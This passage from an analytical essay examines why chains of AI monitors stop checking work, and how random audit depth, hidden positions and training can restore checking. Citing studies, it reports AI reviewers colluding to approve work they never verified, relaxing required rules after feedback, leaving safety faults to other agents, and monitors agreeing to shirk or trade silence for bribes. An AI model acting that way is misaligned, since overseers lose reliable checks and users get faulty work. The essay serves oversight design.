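The wording of the task matters too. In a game about bluffing, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that GPT-4o Mini bluffed in 8% of the cases they examined when the instructions told a story about claims and challenges, but in about two-thirds when the instructions were formal or minimal. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59% of the time with all three wordings. A rate measured in a game with abstract labels may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model does when it reviews billing code.

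### What a direct test would have to vary

Experiments in which AI agents verify one another's work are closer to monitoring than these games are. To test for unravelling, researchers would also need to vary how many levels follow each monitor and tell the monitor that number. Suppose a chain has four levels, and a monitor's only reason to check is that the next level might catch it shirking. Different kinds of monitor would then behave as follows:

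| Kind of monitor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always checks out of habit | Checks | Checks | Checks | Checks |
| Reacts only to being last | Checks | Checks | Checks | Shirks |
| Looks one level ahead | Checks | Checks | Shirks | Shirks |
| Reasons back from the end | Shirks | Shirks | Shirks | Shirks |

A monitor that never checks, whatever its incentives, would also produce the bottom row. To tell such a monitor from one that responds to incentives, the researchers could replace level 4 with a program that checks level 3's work in a stated share of cases. With the costs and penalties used earlier, level 3 should start checking once that share passes 20%. Levels 1 and 2 should then start checking too, but only if they foresee how level 3 will respond.

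Researchers also have to vary the disincentive to check, because backward induction makes no prediction when there is none. They could change the amount of code to check or limit how much the monitor can write. They could also compare a penalty stated in the instructions with one built into training, since a model may respond to only one.

A monitor could also miss faults because it lacks the ability to find them. To test for this, the researchers would need code with known faults, and would have to give the same cases to monitors that expect a reliable check every time. If a monitor misses a fault under both conditions, it probably can't recognise that fault. If it misses more faults when it believes it is last, that would point to shirking, especially if its log shows that it never opened the file. If the log shows that it found a fault but left it out of its report, it may be colluding.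 To investigate that, the researchers would have to vary whether monitors can communicate, whether they expect to meet again and whether they are copies of one model.

Telling a monitor that it is last might make it more careful, because nothing after it can catch a fault it misses. The test should therefore use several wordings. Researchers could tell some monitors only how many levels there are, stress to others that they are the final safeguard, and give a third group no information about their position.

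Researchers would need about 400 cases under each condition to detect a fall in the checking rate from 60% to 50% by the usual statistical standards. They would also have to allow the monitor enough output to finish its report. If a report was still missing, they would have to record it as missing, not as an approval or a skipped check.

In a longer version of the test, monitors could learn from records of earlier cases or through training, and researchers could track whether shirking spreads from the last level to earlier ones.

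## How AI reviewers come to approve unchecked work

A chain of monitors can unravel by backward induction only if the monitors know where the chain ends and look ahead to that point, or learn the effects of the ending through training. AI reviewers can also stop checking for a simpler reason. Experience teaches them that approving work gets better results than following the rules. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) followed this process case by case in *PROVE*. All ten pairs of agents without special training obeyed the rule in the first case and had broken it by the sixth.

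### A rule the agents cannot satisfy

The experiment uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed. Two agents running on the same model work through ten episodes, each with these steps:

1. Each agent does its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function matches its specification. Software keeps a log of every tool the agent uses.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
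3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only after receiving the other's complete log.
4. Both agents learn whether their verdicts were correct about the work. Each then writes itself a private note, which stays in its memory along with everything else that has happened.

The logs typically run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but the messages from one agent can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so the rule requires the agent receiving it to reject the work. However, an agent earns 10 points if its verdict matches the true quality of its partner's work, and 10 more if the partner's verdict on the agent's work is also accurate, whether or not either verdict followed the rule.

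### Why approving pays

Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. An agent without the log scores an average of 10p points for its own verdict if it accepts and 10(1 − p) if it rejects, so accepting scores higher whenever p is above 1/2. The untrained model in the experiment solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting blindly averaged about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected would have its verdict marked "wrong" in about 87 of every 100 episodes.

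In the auditors' game described earlier, staying silent benefited an auditor only if the partner was likely to return the favour. Here, accepting benefits the reviewer in the same episode, whatever the partner does. The benefit would be the same at a last meeting that both agents knew about, so a known end would not stop this kind of collusion.

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues show how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose an agent scores 1 for accepting correct work and −(1 + λ) for accepting faulty work, where λ is the extra penalty. It scores −1 for rejecting correct work and 1 for rejecting faulty work. Without the log, its average scores are:

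- p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) for accepting;
- (1 − p) − p for rejecting.

Accepting scores higher unless λ is at least (4p − 2)/(1 − p). The required penalty rises steeply as the partner improves:

| Probability that the work is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.87 | about 11 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

As workers become more accurate, reviewers have more reason not to check their work, because accepting it unchecked leads to a penalty less often. The penalty therefore has to grow as workers improve. If an overseer sets it correctly for workers that are right 87% of the time, it will be too small once they are right 95% of the time.

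Feedback in a company could be even more one-sided than in this game. If a reviewer blocks a sound change to the billing code, the developer will probably complain the same day, but it may be weeks before the overseer hears about a faulty change that the reviewer approved.

### How the rule wears away

Luo and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on ten sequences of tasks. They then trained the model to follow the rule and ran the same sequences again. The table shows in how many of the ten pairs both agents accepted without the log.

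| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, both agents accepted in 65.0% of all episodes but never in the first, so the model understood the rule and followed it at first. An untrained agent gave in after an average of two rejections that the feedback marked as wrong. The chance of giving in rose from 30% after the first such rejection to 83% after the third.

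The agents' private notes record the change. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". In the runs that Shi and his co-authors published, 98 of the 100 agents using this model wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. When an agent that was still rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted in the next episode 64% of the time, compared with 11% after any other kind of note. The notes may help cause the change, or they may only record a change that the feedback has already caused.

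Relaxing the rule left the check almost useless for stopping faulty work. The agents gave 200 verdicts in these runs, 26 of them on faulty work, and the untrained agents accepted 21 of the 26. The message limit only partly explains this. In a version of the game where the agents could send complete logs, untrained agents still accepted work without receiving one in 47.5% of verdicts. The figure was still 35% when the researchers ignored differences in punctuation and formatting between the log and the copy that arrived.

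On the same ten sequences in the earlier study, other models colluded in between 14.0% of episodes (Gemma 4 31B) and 85.0% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82.0%. The incentive alone can't explain these differences, because Gemma solved slightly more tasks than Gemini 3.7 Flash and so had at least as much to gain from accepting.

### Training agents to keep the rule

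PROVE is also the name of the training method, which scores a verdict by the evidence behind it. An agent that has not received the complete log scores −1 for accepting and 0 for rejecting, so rejecting is always better, however often the partner is right. With the log, an agent scores 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that always rejected would miss the points for approving sound work. The scores affect only the training. During the game, the agents still see the original feedback, which marks their rejections as wrong.

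After 192 practice games of six episodes each, the collusion rate fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The trained agents accepted only one of the 26 faulty pieces of work. They solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before training, a difference well within chance. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, to maintain that success rate. In a shorter run without that reward, success fell to 80.8%, compared with 86.7% with it.

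In games where the log could arrive, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once it did, almost the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject. They also kept to the rule when the researchers reworded it, halved the message limit, or doubled the limit.

The trained agents still received misleading feedback, which contradicted 86% of their rejections, compared with 91% for untrained agents. But after such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule only 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. They then acted on the note in 9% of cases, compared with 72% before training.

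Luo and colleagues also paired a trained agent with an untrained one. The trained agent accepted without checking the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0%, about as often as untrained agents did when paired with each other. So a monitor can stay careful alongside a careless partner without making that partner more careful. An overseer of a chain would have to train the monitors at every level, or penalize careless monitors when the next level catches them.

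This evidence comes from a single game, and the method does not suit rules that take judgement to check.

### What ends collusion once it has formed

Training changes the agents before they start work, but an overseer may discover that its monitors have already begun approving each other's work. Cahyono studied this with a shorter version of the same game. He let each pair play until both agents had accepted without the log in two episodes, saved their history, and then resumed the game from that point several times, making a different change each time. He tested 15 pairs for each of three models. The table gives the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

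| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; rewards continue | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewards stop, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty, explained | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Rewards stop, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Rewards stop, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

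Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start the collusion. But once pairs were in the habit of colluding, they mostly continued without the reward. One DeepSeek agent reasoned, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept."

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the complete log. In theory, it was large enough to make rejecting the better choice, because accepting now earned 10p − 10 on average, which is below zero, while rejecting still earned 10(1 − p). But it had little effect when agents saw only a lower score and had to work out why. A message naming the broken rule sharply reduced collusion in GPT-6 Luna, but the other two models still colluded in more than 80% of episodes. So an overseer can't assume that agents will respond to a new incentive as quickly as they did to the old one.

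Replacing one of the agents also gave mixed results. When the rewards had stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted unchecked work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6 Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the rewards continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept unchecked work too. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

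Rotation worked much better in Abbink's bribery experiment, where officials took bribes partly because they hoped to deal with the same firm again. The agents in Cahyono's game had instead come to believe that a summary was good enough evidence, and they could apply that belief to any partner.

Wiping both agents' memories ended collusion in every pair, but keeping part of the memory was often enough to sustain it. Deleting past messages stopped GPT-6 Luna from colluding but had no effect on DeepSeek. In a small trial with five GPT-6 Luna pairs, Cahyono stopped the rewards and let the agents remember only their last five episodes. They colluded in 24% of the next five episodes and in none of the five after that, when they could no longer remember being rewarded. Pairs with full memories continued to collude in 72% of episodes. If the rewards continue, however, collusion can return after a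 wipe. Fresh DeepSeek pairs all colluded again within five episodes.

The most reliable remedy was to remove the limit on messages, so that the agents could follow the rule. Cahyono then made one agent's work faulty on purpose. GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek partners that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases, and Gemini partners in 2 of 45, without a memory wipe or a penalty. In the billing example, the equivalent would be to give the auditor the reviewer's full log instead of a summary.

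These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a trial with five pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents searching databases, collusion fell to one episode in 25 when the agents were told that rewards had stopped.

### Leaving the check to someone else

Checking can also fail from the start, without misleading feedback. In *Bystander intervention in emergencies* (1968), the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané studied diffusion of responsibility, in which people are less likely to act on a problem when others could. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in teams of Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026).

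One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both on the available data. In some runs, a single agent did the whole task. In others, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

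The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a model's results on one task are a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on another.

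Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Agents that did notice were also less likely to try to fix the fault. Some said that another agent should deal with it, and others said nothing. Each agent tended to stay within its own part of the job, which is often what a user wants, but nobody had the job of checking the whole.

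In the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 when the statistical analysis controlled for whether anyone tested the program, saw harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but the analysis can't prove it because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only about 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

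The researchers then tried to close the gap. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, the programmers reviewed one another or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system, or telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for it, did not reliably help either. Appointing a safety lead, a single programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to edit any file, worked better. So did having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points.

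| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 12 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 5 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 9 |

The figures for the group chat in the sepsis task and the safety lead in the news task were not statistically significant. The combination was the most reliable, though it did not do quite as well as a single agent in the news task. The safety lead made the sepsis teams test their programs more, while the document seems to have made individual programmers more cautious without increasing testing.

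A later monitor in a chain can rely on an earlier one's judgement instead of checking the work itself. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, built a two-level chain modelled on academic peer review. An AI area chair read a paper and its reviews and made a recommendation. An AI programme chair then saw the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision. In 944 cases, three of the four reviews were vague and argued against the paper's real outcome. The programme chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of them, and just under half of the final decisions followed the vague majority. When the researchers told the programme chair to decide independently and to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939 cases. Some of this agreement may have been independent, since both chairs could read the same paper, but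 the programme chair corrected very few of the area chair's mistakes.

### Telling the three explanations apart

An overseer that finds unchecked approvals on file could be looking at the result of backward induction, learned approval or diffusion of responsibility. They should leave different traces:

| | Backward induction | Learned approval | Diffusion of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which monitor fails first** | The last | Any monitor whose correct rejections bring bad feedback | Any monitor that expects others to cover the problem |
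| **When it fails** | In the first case if monitors look ahead, or later if they learn through training | After several cases | In the first case |
| **Effect of wiping memory** | None if monitors still know their position | Checking returns, at least for a time | None |
| **Effect of hiding the end** | Can restore checking | None | None, or less checking |

An overseer who looks at only one series of cases can mistake late failures for a reaction to the approaching end. In Luo and colleagues' game, agents checked properly early on and failed towards the end, but they had no fixed end to reason back from, because the prompts Cahyono reproduces from the game never state the number of episodes. They also didn't wait for the last episode, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's games.

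A longer series would separate the two explanations. Suppose agents that know the length start to fail in episode 8 of 10. In a series of 20, they should start to fail at around episode 18 if they are reacting to the end, or still at around episode 8 if they are reacting to feedback. If agents learned backward induction over many series, the first failure would move earlier from one series to the next, which is the pattern Jung and colleagues looked for.

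Hiding the end can help only against backward induction. It did not prevent learned approval in these experiments, where the end was hidden and accepting was rewarded in every episode. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found high cooperation in games with a hidden end, but this is not evidence that hiding it helps, because they ran no matching games with a known end. Hiding the end might even make diffusion of responsibility worse, because the last monitor could then leave a problem to a later level that doesn't exist.

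The explanations can also combine. Suppose the auditor at level 2 of the billing chain checks every review at first but gradually learns from feedback to approve them unread. With the numbers used earlier, once the auditor checks fewer than one case in five, a level 1 reviewer that responds to incentives does better by shirking. The failure then spreads backwards to level 1, even though it didn't start at the end of the chain.

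Some unchecked approvals fit none of the three. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) found that AI summaries and stored notes often kept the claim that someone had authorised an action but dropped the warning that nobody had verified it. In a test with that warning removed, the small model Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of risky actions, up from 5%. A monitor in this position may read everything it receives and have no reason to shirk. To recognise such a case, the overseer would have to compare what the monitor received with the original record.

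## Random audit depth

An overseer can avoid a fixed last level by randomly deciding after each report whether to add another level. In the billing-code chain, a program might draw a random number once the level 1 reviewer files its report. With probability 0.2, the program passes the review to a level 2 auditor, and otherwise the case closes. The program draws again after the auditor's report, and so on. The number of levels used in a case is its audit depth, and the chance that another level follows is the continuation probability.

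Most cases would still close after level 1. But a monitor can't know while it works that nobody will check it, because there is always a 0.2 chance of a further level. With the costs and penalties used earlier, that chance is just enough to make checking worthwhile, provided that the next monitor would check.

### The lowest probability that works

Levine and Modica (2016), in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, worked out the best continuation probability for an arrangement of this kind. They answer Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians by saying that the guardians must guard each other, and that for this "the game should not have a definite ending".

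In the model, a group of at least three equal members, such as a farm lobby, agrees on an action that requires effort from each member. The members then form a circle and hold rounds of audits, in which each member audits a neighbour. In the first round, the auditor checks whether the neighbour did what the group agreed. In later rounds, it checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. After each round, there is another with a probability that the group chose at the start.

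An audit produces a good or a bad signal about the neighbour, and a bad signal costs the neighbour a penalty, P. The signals are noisy. A member who did the previous audit gets a bad signal with probability f, and a member who skipped it gets one with a higher probability, s. An audit costs the auditor c. If the continuation probability is δ, and the next member will do its audit if there is another round, an auditor's average losses are:

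- c + δfP for auditing;
- δsP for skipping the audit.

Auditing is at least as good as skipping if

δ ≥ c/((s − f)P).

A higher δ would also keep auditors honest, but every extra round takes more effort from the members and produces more mistaken penalties. The best choice is therefore the lowest δ that meets the condition. Levine and Modica add that the group can raise δ slightly above this level, at a small loss, so that members strictly prefer to audit.

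In the running example, c is 2, s is 0.5, f is 0 and P is 20, so the lowest δ is the threshold of 0.2 found earlier. Once a first audit happens, the expected number of audits is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. An overseer with 1,000 reviews from level 1 could expect 200 audits at level 2, 40 at level 3, 8 at level 4 and 2 at all later levels together. A fixed chain of three monitors would need 2,000 audits beyond level 1, and it would unravel.

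The same method gives the probability of the first audit. Suppose the worker saves 3 by not testing its code, and a reviewer would notice half the time. With a penalty of 20, a 0.3 chance of a review is enough to deter the worker, so the overseer would need only 0.375 checks per change on average. This calculation covers only deliberate neglect, and an overseer that also wants to catch honest mistakes has a reason to review every change.

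Levine and Modica also show that only the chance of each audit being audited matters, so the draws need not form a single chain that stops at a random point. An overseer could wait until the end of the day and pick 200 of the 1,000 reviews for level 2, then 40 of those audits for level 3. It would have to return to separate random draws once only a few audits remained, because picking exactly a fifth each time would eventually leave a level that everyone knew was the last.

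### Mistaken penalties

Noise raises the required probability. In the table, some honest monitors get a bad signal, and the other numbers are the same as in the running example. The last column gives the share of honest monitors that lose 20 by mistake.

| Chance of a bad signal about an honest monitor | Lowest continuation probability | Average number of levels | Honest monitors penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
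| 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 2 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 1 | No end | – |

In the last row, the audits would deter shirking only if they went on forever, so the method fails. For it to work, the overseer would have to make the audits more accurate or cheaper, or raise the penalty.

If the scheme works and every monitor checks, every penalty is a mistake. An overseer that understood this might want to waive the penalties, but monitors that expected a waiver would have no reason to check. The overseer therefore needs commitment, the ability to bind itself in advance to penalties it might later prefer to waive.

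### Why honest checking is not guaranteed

A random audit depth makes honest checking possible but doesn't rule out universal shirking. If the reviewer at level 1 expects the auditor at level 2 to shirk whenever the draw selects it, the reviewer has no reason to check, and the same is true at every later level. Universal shirking is therefore an equilibrium at any continuation probability, even 1. The monitors would also prefer it, because it spares them the effort of checking.

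A monitor checks only if the continuation probability, multiplied by its confidence that the next monitor would check, is at least 0.2. An overseer can therefore make checking depend less on the monitors' trust in one another by choosing a higher continuation probability.

| Continuation probability | Average number of levels | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 80% |
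| 0.40 | 1.67 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25% |

At the theoretical optimum of 0.2, any doubt that the next monitor will check makes shirking the better choice. At 0.5, a monitor will check even if it thinks the next one will probably shirk, but the overseer must audit an average of 2 levels per case instead of 1.25.

### What a known maximum does

An overseer with a limited budget might want to stop at level 10 regardless of the draws. With a continuation probability of 0.2, only about one case in two million would get that far. But if the monitors know about the limit, the original argument applies again. The monitor at level 10 shirks because no monitor follows it. The monitor at level 9 has a 0.2 chance of being followed, but only by a monitor that will shirk, so it shirks too. The failure spreads back to level 1, and the same would happen with a maximum of 100 levels.

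This result depends on foresight. Monitors that learned only from experience would almost never reach level 10, so they would have little chance to learn to shirk there. The maximum depth also does no harm if the monitor at level 10 checks often enough for some other reason. For level 9 to check, the continuation probability multiplied by the probability that level 10 checks must be at least 0.2. If the continuation probability is 0.2, level 10 would have to check every time, but if it is 0.5, checking 40% of the time would be enough. Level 9 would then check, and so would every earlier level.

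Some economists think that a random ending can never fully remove the problem. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) report an objection by Selten and two co-authors that people in a laboratory know the experimenter cannot continue for ever, so backward induction still applies. A company with a finite computing budget cannot continue for ever either. Strictly, the argument needs only some limit that is common knowledge among the monitors, even if it is a billion levels, but a real monitor seems unlikely to reason back from a point that far away.

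### Doubt about the length of a game

In repeated games, much smaller doubts about the ending are enough. Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999) makes this precise for a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds, T. The players' information comes close to common knowledge of T in three ways:

- They always know T to within a fixed number of rounds.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, they know T exactly. Each also knows that the other knows it, and so on for about εT steps.
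- The deviation of T from its expected value is exponentially small.

If T is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, there is a 99% chance that both players know the exact length and that each knows the other knows it, and so on for about ten steps. Common knowledge would require infinitely many steps, and this gap is enough to allow a subgame-perfect equilibrium close to full cooperation.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) gives a more intuitive example. Two partners choose in each round whether to work. Working lowers a partner's own payoff by P and raises the other's by R. Each privately knows when she will leave, and the partnership ends when the first one does. Suppose one partner has two rounds left. Her colleague probably expects to continue for longer and will work in the next round only if the first partner works now. So the first partner works now and shirks only in her last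 round. If each partner has a chance δ of staying for another round, this cooperation is an equilibrium when δ² is at least P/R, the same condition that would apply if neither knew her own leaving date.

The simple strategy fails if the two partners are very likely to leave on the same date, because a partner who is about to leave then expects her colleague to shirk in the next round anyway. Salmi proves that long cooperation is still possible unless the dates are certain to coincide. Each partner cooperates at first and starts to randomise between working and shirking as her own leaving date approaches.

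Both results rely on players who move more than once. A partner works today to influence what her colleague does tomorrow, but a monitor that acts only once has no later round in which to benefit from such influence. Random audit depth works in a chain because it creates a large chance of a further check, not because it makes the monitors slightly unsure how long the chain is.

### Experiments with random endings

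Experiments suggest that a random ending changes people's behaviour, at least once they have some experience. The main comparison is *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), in which 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In some sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game continued. In others, players knew the exact number of rounds, which matched the average length of the random games. After the first three games, when players were still learning, they cooperated about 9% of the time if there was no chance of another round, 27% if the chance was 1/2 and 37% if it was 3/4.

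The next table compares the random games that lasted four rounds on average with games of exactly four rounds, as percentages of cooperative choices.

| Round | Random ending | Fixed ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| 2 | 40.8 | 21.6 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 19.0 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 10.6 |

Players in the two conditions could expect the same number of rounds at the start, so the difference in round 1 must come from the type of ending, not the length.

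Small changes in payoffs also affected cooperation roughly as theory predicts. Dal Bó used two versions of the game. By the condition given earlier for lasting silence between two auditors, cooperation needs a continuation probability of about 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first version and 19% in the second. Most pairs did not cooperate even in the second version, where cooperation was an equilibrium.

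Normann and Wallace found a weaker effect. Each of their 40 pairs played a single game of at least 22 rounds, under one of four rules about the ending. Over the first 22 rounds, the cooperation rates were:

- 41.8% when players knew that the game would end after round 22;
- 51.1% when the instructions did not state the length;
- 60.0% when each further round had a probability of 1/6;
- 61.3% when each further round had a probability of 5/6.

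None of the differences was statistically significant. Each rule was tested on only ten pairs, whose cooperation ranged from almost none to complete, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Still, the near-identical results for 1/6 and 5/6 are hard to reconcile with the theory, which allows cooperation only at the higher probability. Cooperation dropped significantly in the last three rounds only when the players knew which round was last. The published version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2012), suggests that people may need to play several games before backward induction strongly affects how they play.

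A larger body of data supports that explanation. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. They estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 in one version of the game would raise first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. They also found that cooperation is high only when cooperating remains worthwhile for players who are quite unsure what their partners will do; the existence of a cooperative equilibrium is not enough. This is a reason for an overseer to choose a probability well above the minimum.

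In groups, the difference appears mainly near the end. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, gave each member of a four-person group five tokens per round to keep or contribute. Early contributions were similar under all the stopping rules. In the last three rounds, people contributed an average of 2.75 tokens when the game had a random ending, 1.89 when they knew it would last 6 rounds and 0.98 when they knew it would last 11.

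Language models may respond less to the size of the probability. Zheng and colleagues repeated Dal Bó's design with their six older models, which cooperated 33%, 38% and 38% of the time when the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 and 3/4. Mentioning a possible future round seems to have affected the models more than its probability did. Such models might behave the same whether an overseer set the probability at 0.15 or 0.25, even though the threshold lies between them.

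In all these experiments, players meet the same partners again and can retaliate, so the results are only indirect evidence about a chain in which each monitor acts once and a stranger checks its work.

### Bribes and agreements to stop

A random depth does not prevent side payments between neighbouring monitors. Suppose level 2 has proof that level 1 shirked, and level 1 would lose 20 if level 2 reported it. Level 2 would lose 20 if level 3 caught it hiding the proof, and level 3 would catch it half the time when a third level takes place. With a continuation probability of 0.2, level 2's expected penalty for silence is only 2, so any payment between 2 and 20 leaves both monitors better off. Even if level 3 always took place, the expected penalty would be only 10, so no continuation probability can prevent the bribe at these penalties. Level 2 could also bribe level 3. This fits Strulovici's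 finding that bribery can defeat even an endless chain.

Monitors that can talk to one another may not need bribes. Levine and Modica point out that once the original work is over, the remaining audits only impose costs on the group, so members who could meet for free would cancel them. In the running example, the remaining audits after any level cost the monitors only 0.5 on average, and a few messages between AI systems may cost less than that. The monitors could not cancel the overseer's draws, but they could all agree to shirk. This agreement needs no enforcement, because a monitor that expects the others to shirk gains nothing by checking.

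An open-ended series of penalties can also work against the overseer. Levine and Modica give the example of a police force in which officers do not report one another's misconduct. Colleagues punish an officer who breaks the silence, and they also punish one who knows of an informer and fails to tell the others. Levine and Modica's evidence for this second kind of punishment comes mainly from films about police corruption. AI monitors could enforce silence in the same way if they could penalise one another, for example by giving low ratings.

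### Choosing the probability, the draw and the maximum

An overseer has to choose a continuation probability without knowing the exact costs and detection rates. If an auditor noticed shirking only a quarter of the time instead of half, the threshold in the running example would double to 0.4. A probability of 0.5 would still be enough, as long as monitors were at least 80% confident that the next one would check. At the original detection rate, raising the penalty to 200 would lower the threshold to 0.02 and the average depth to about 1.02 levels. But a shirking monitor would then be penalized only once in 100 cases, so a model that learns from experience would have few penalties to learn from. A guilty monitor would also be willing to pay up to 200 for silence.

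The monitors should not control the draw, which should preferably be automatic. After a satisfactory report, the overseer can save money by skipping the next level, and monitors that came to expect this would stop checking. The timing of the draw also matters. If the program drew in advance and each monitor learned whether another level would follow its own, level 1 would know in 80% of cases that nobody would check its review, and it could safely skip those reviews.

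Monitors also have to believe that the draw is real. Dal Bó's players could watch the die, but an AI monitor usually has only its instructions as evidence, and it may have seen many cases in which no further level appeared. A developer could train the monitors on cases with real draws and real penalties, so that their behaviour does not depend on trusting the prompt.

A maximum depth saves almost no work when the continuation probability is low. With a probability of 0.2, only about one case in ten million would go beyond level 10, and even with 0.5, only about one in 1,000 would. A maximum that the monitors know about also lets them apply backward induction from the last level. An overseer that must set a maximum could keep it secret, or assign the last level to a monitor with a separate reason to check.

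## Monitors that do not know whether they are last

An overseer can keep the chain at a fixed length and hide each monitor's position from it, instead of randomising the audit depth. In the billing-code chain, all three monitors would then work on every case, but the monitor at level 3 would not know that it is last.

Suppose a monitor thinks it is last with probability q and expects any later monitor to check. Checking costs it 2. If it shirks, there is a 1 − q chance that another monitor follows, and that monitor would catch it half the time, at a cost of 20. So shirking costs 10(1 − q) on average, and checking is at least as good if

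10(1 − q) ≥ 2, or equivalently q ≤ 0.8.

A monitor that knows only that the chain has three levels, and that it is equally likely to be at any of them, puts q, its probability of being last, at 1/3. It expects to lose about 6.7 by shirking, so it checks. The other monitors have the same information, so they check too. Monitors would still check in a chain of two, where q is 1/2.

The condition is stricter when a monitor doubts that a later monitor would check. If a later monitor would check with probability s, then (1 − q)s must be at least 0.2, so s must be at least 0.3 with three levels and at least 0.4 with two. Hiding each monitor's position also requires more audits than randomizing the depth. Even a chain of two needs one audit per review, four times as many as a random depth with a continuation probability of 0.2.

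### A hidden position or a hidden auditor

An overseer can hide the end of a chain in two ways. In a position-blind chain, the monitor at level 3 is last but cannot tell. In a chain with a hidden auditor, level 3 appears to be last, but an auditor that the monitors cannot see checks some of its work.

A chain of monitors that do not know their positions works if each one believes there is at least a 0.2 chance that another monitor will check it. The overseer can create this belief honestly by telling the monitors how many levels there are and withholding only their positions. Hiding the positions is hard because the material a monitor reads normally reveals its level. Level 1 reads code, level 2 reads a review of the code, and level 3 reads an audit of the review. To hide the level, the overseer would have to give every monitor the same kind of file, such as the code and one anonymous report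 in a fixed format. For level 1, that report could be the worker's account of its own tests.

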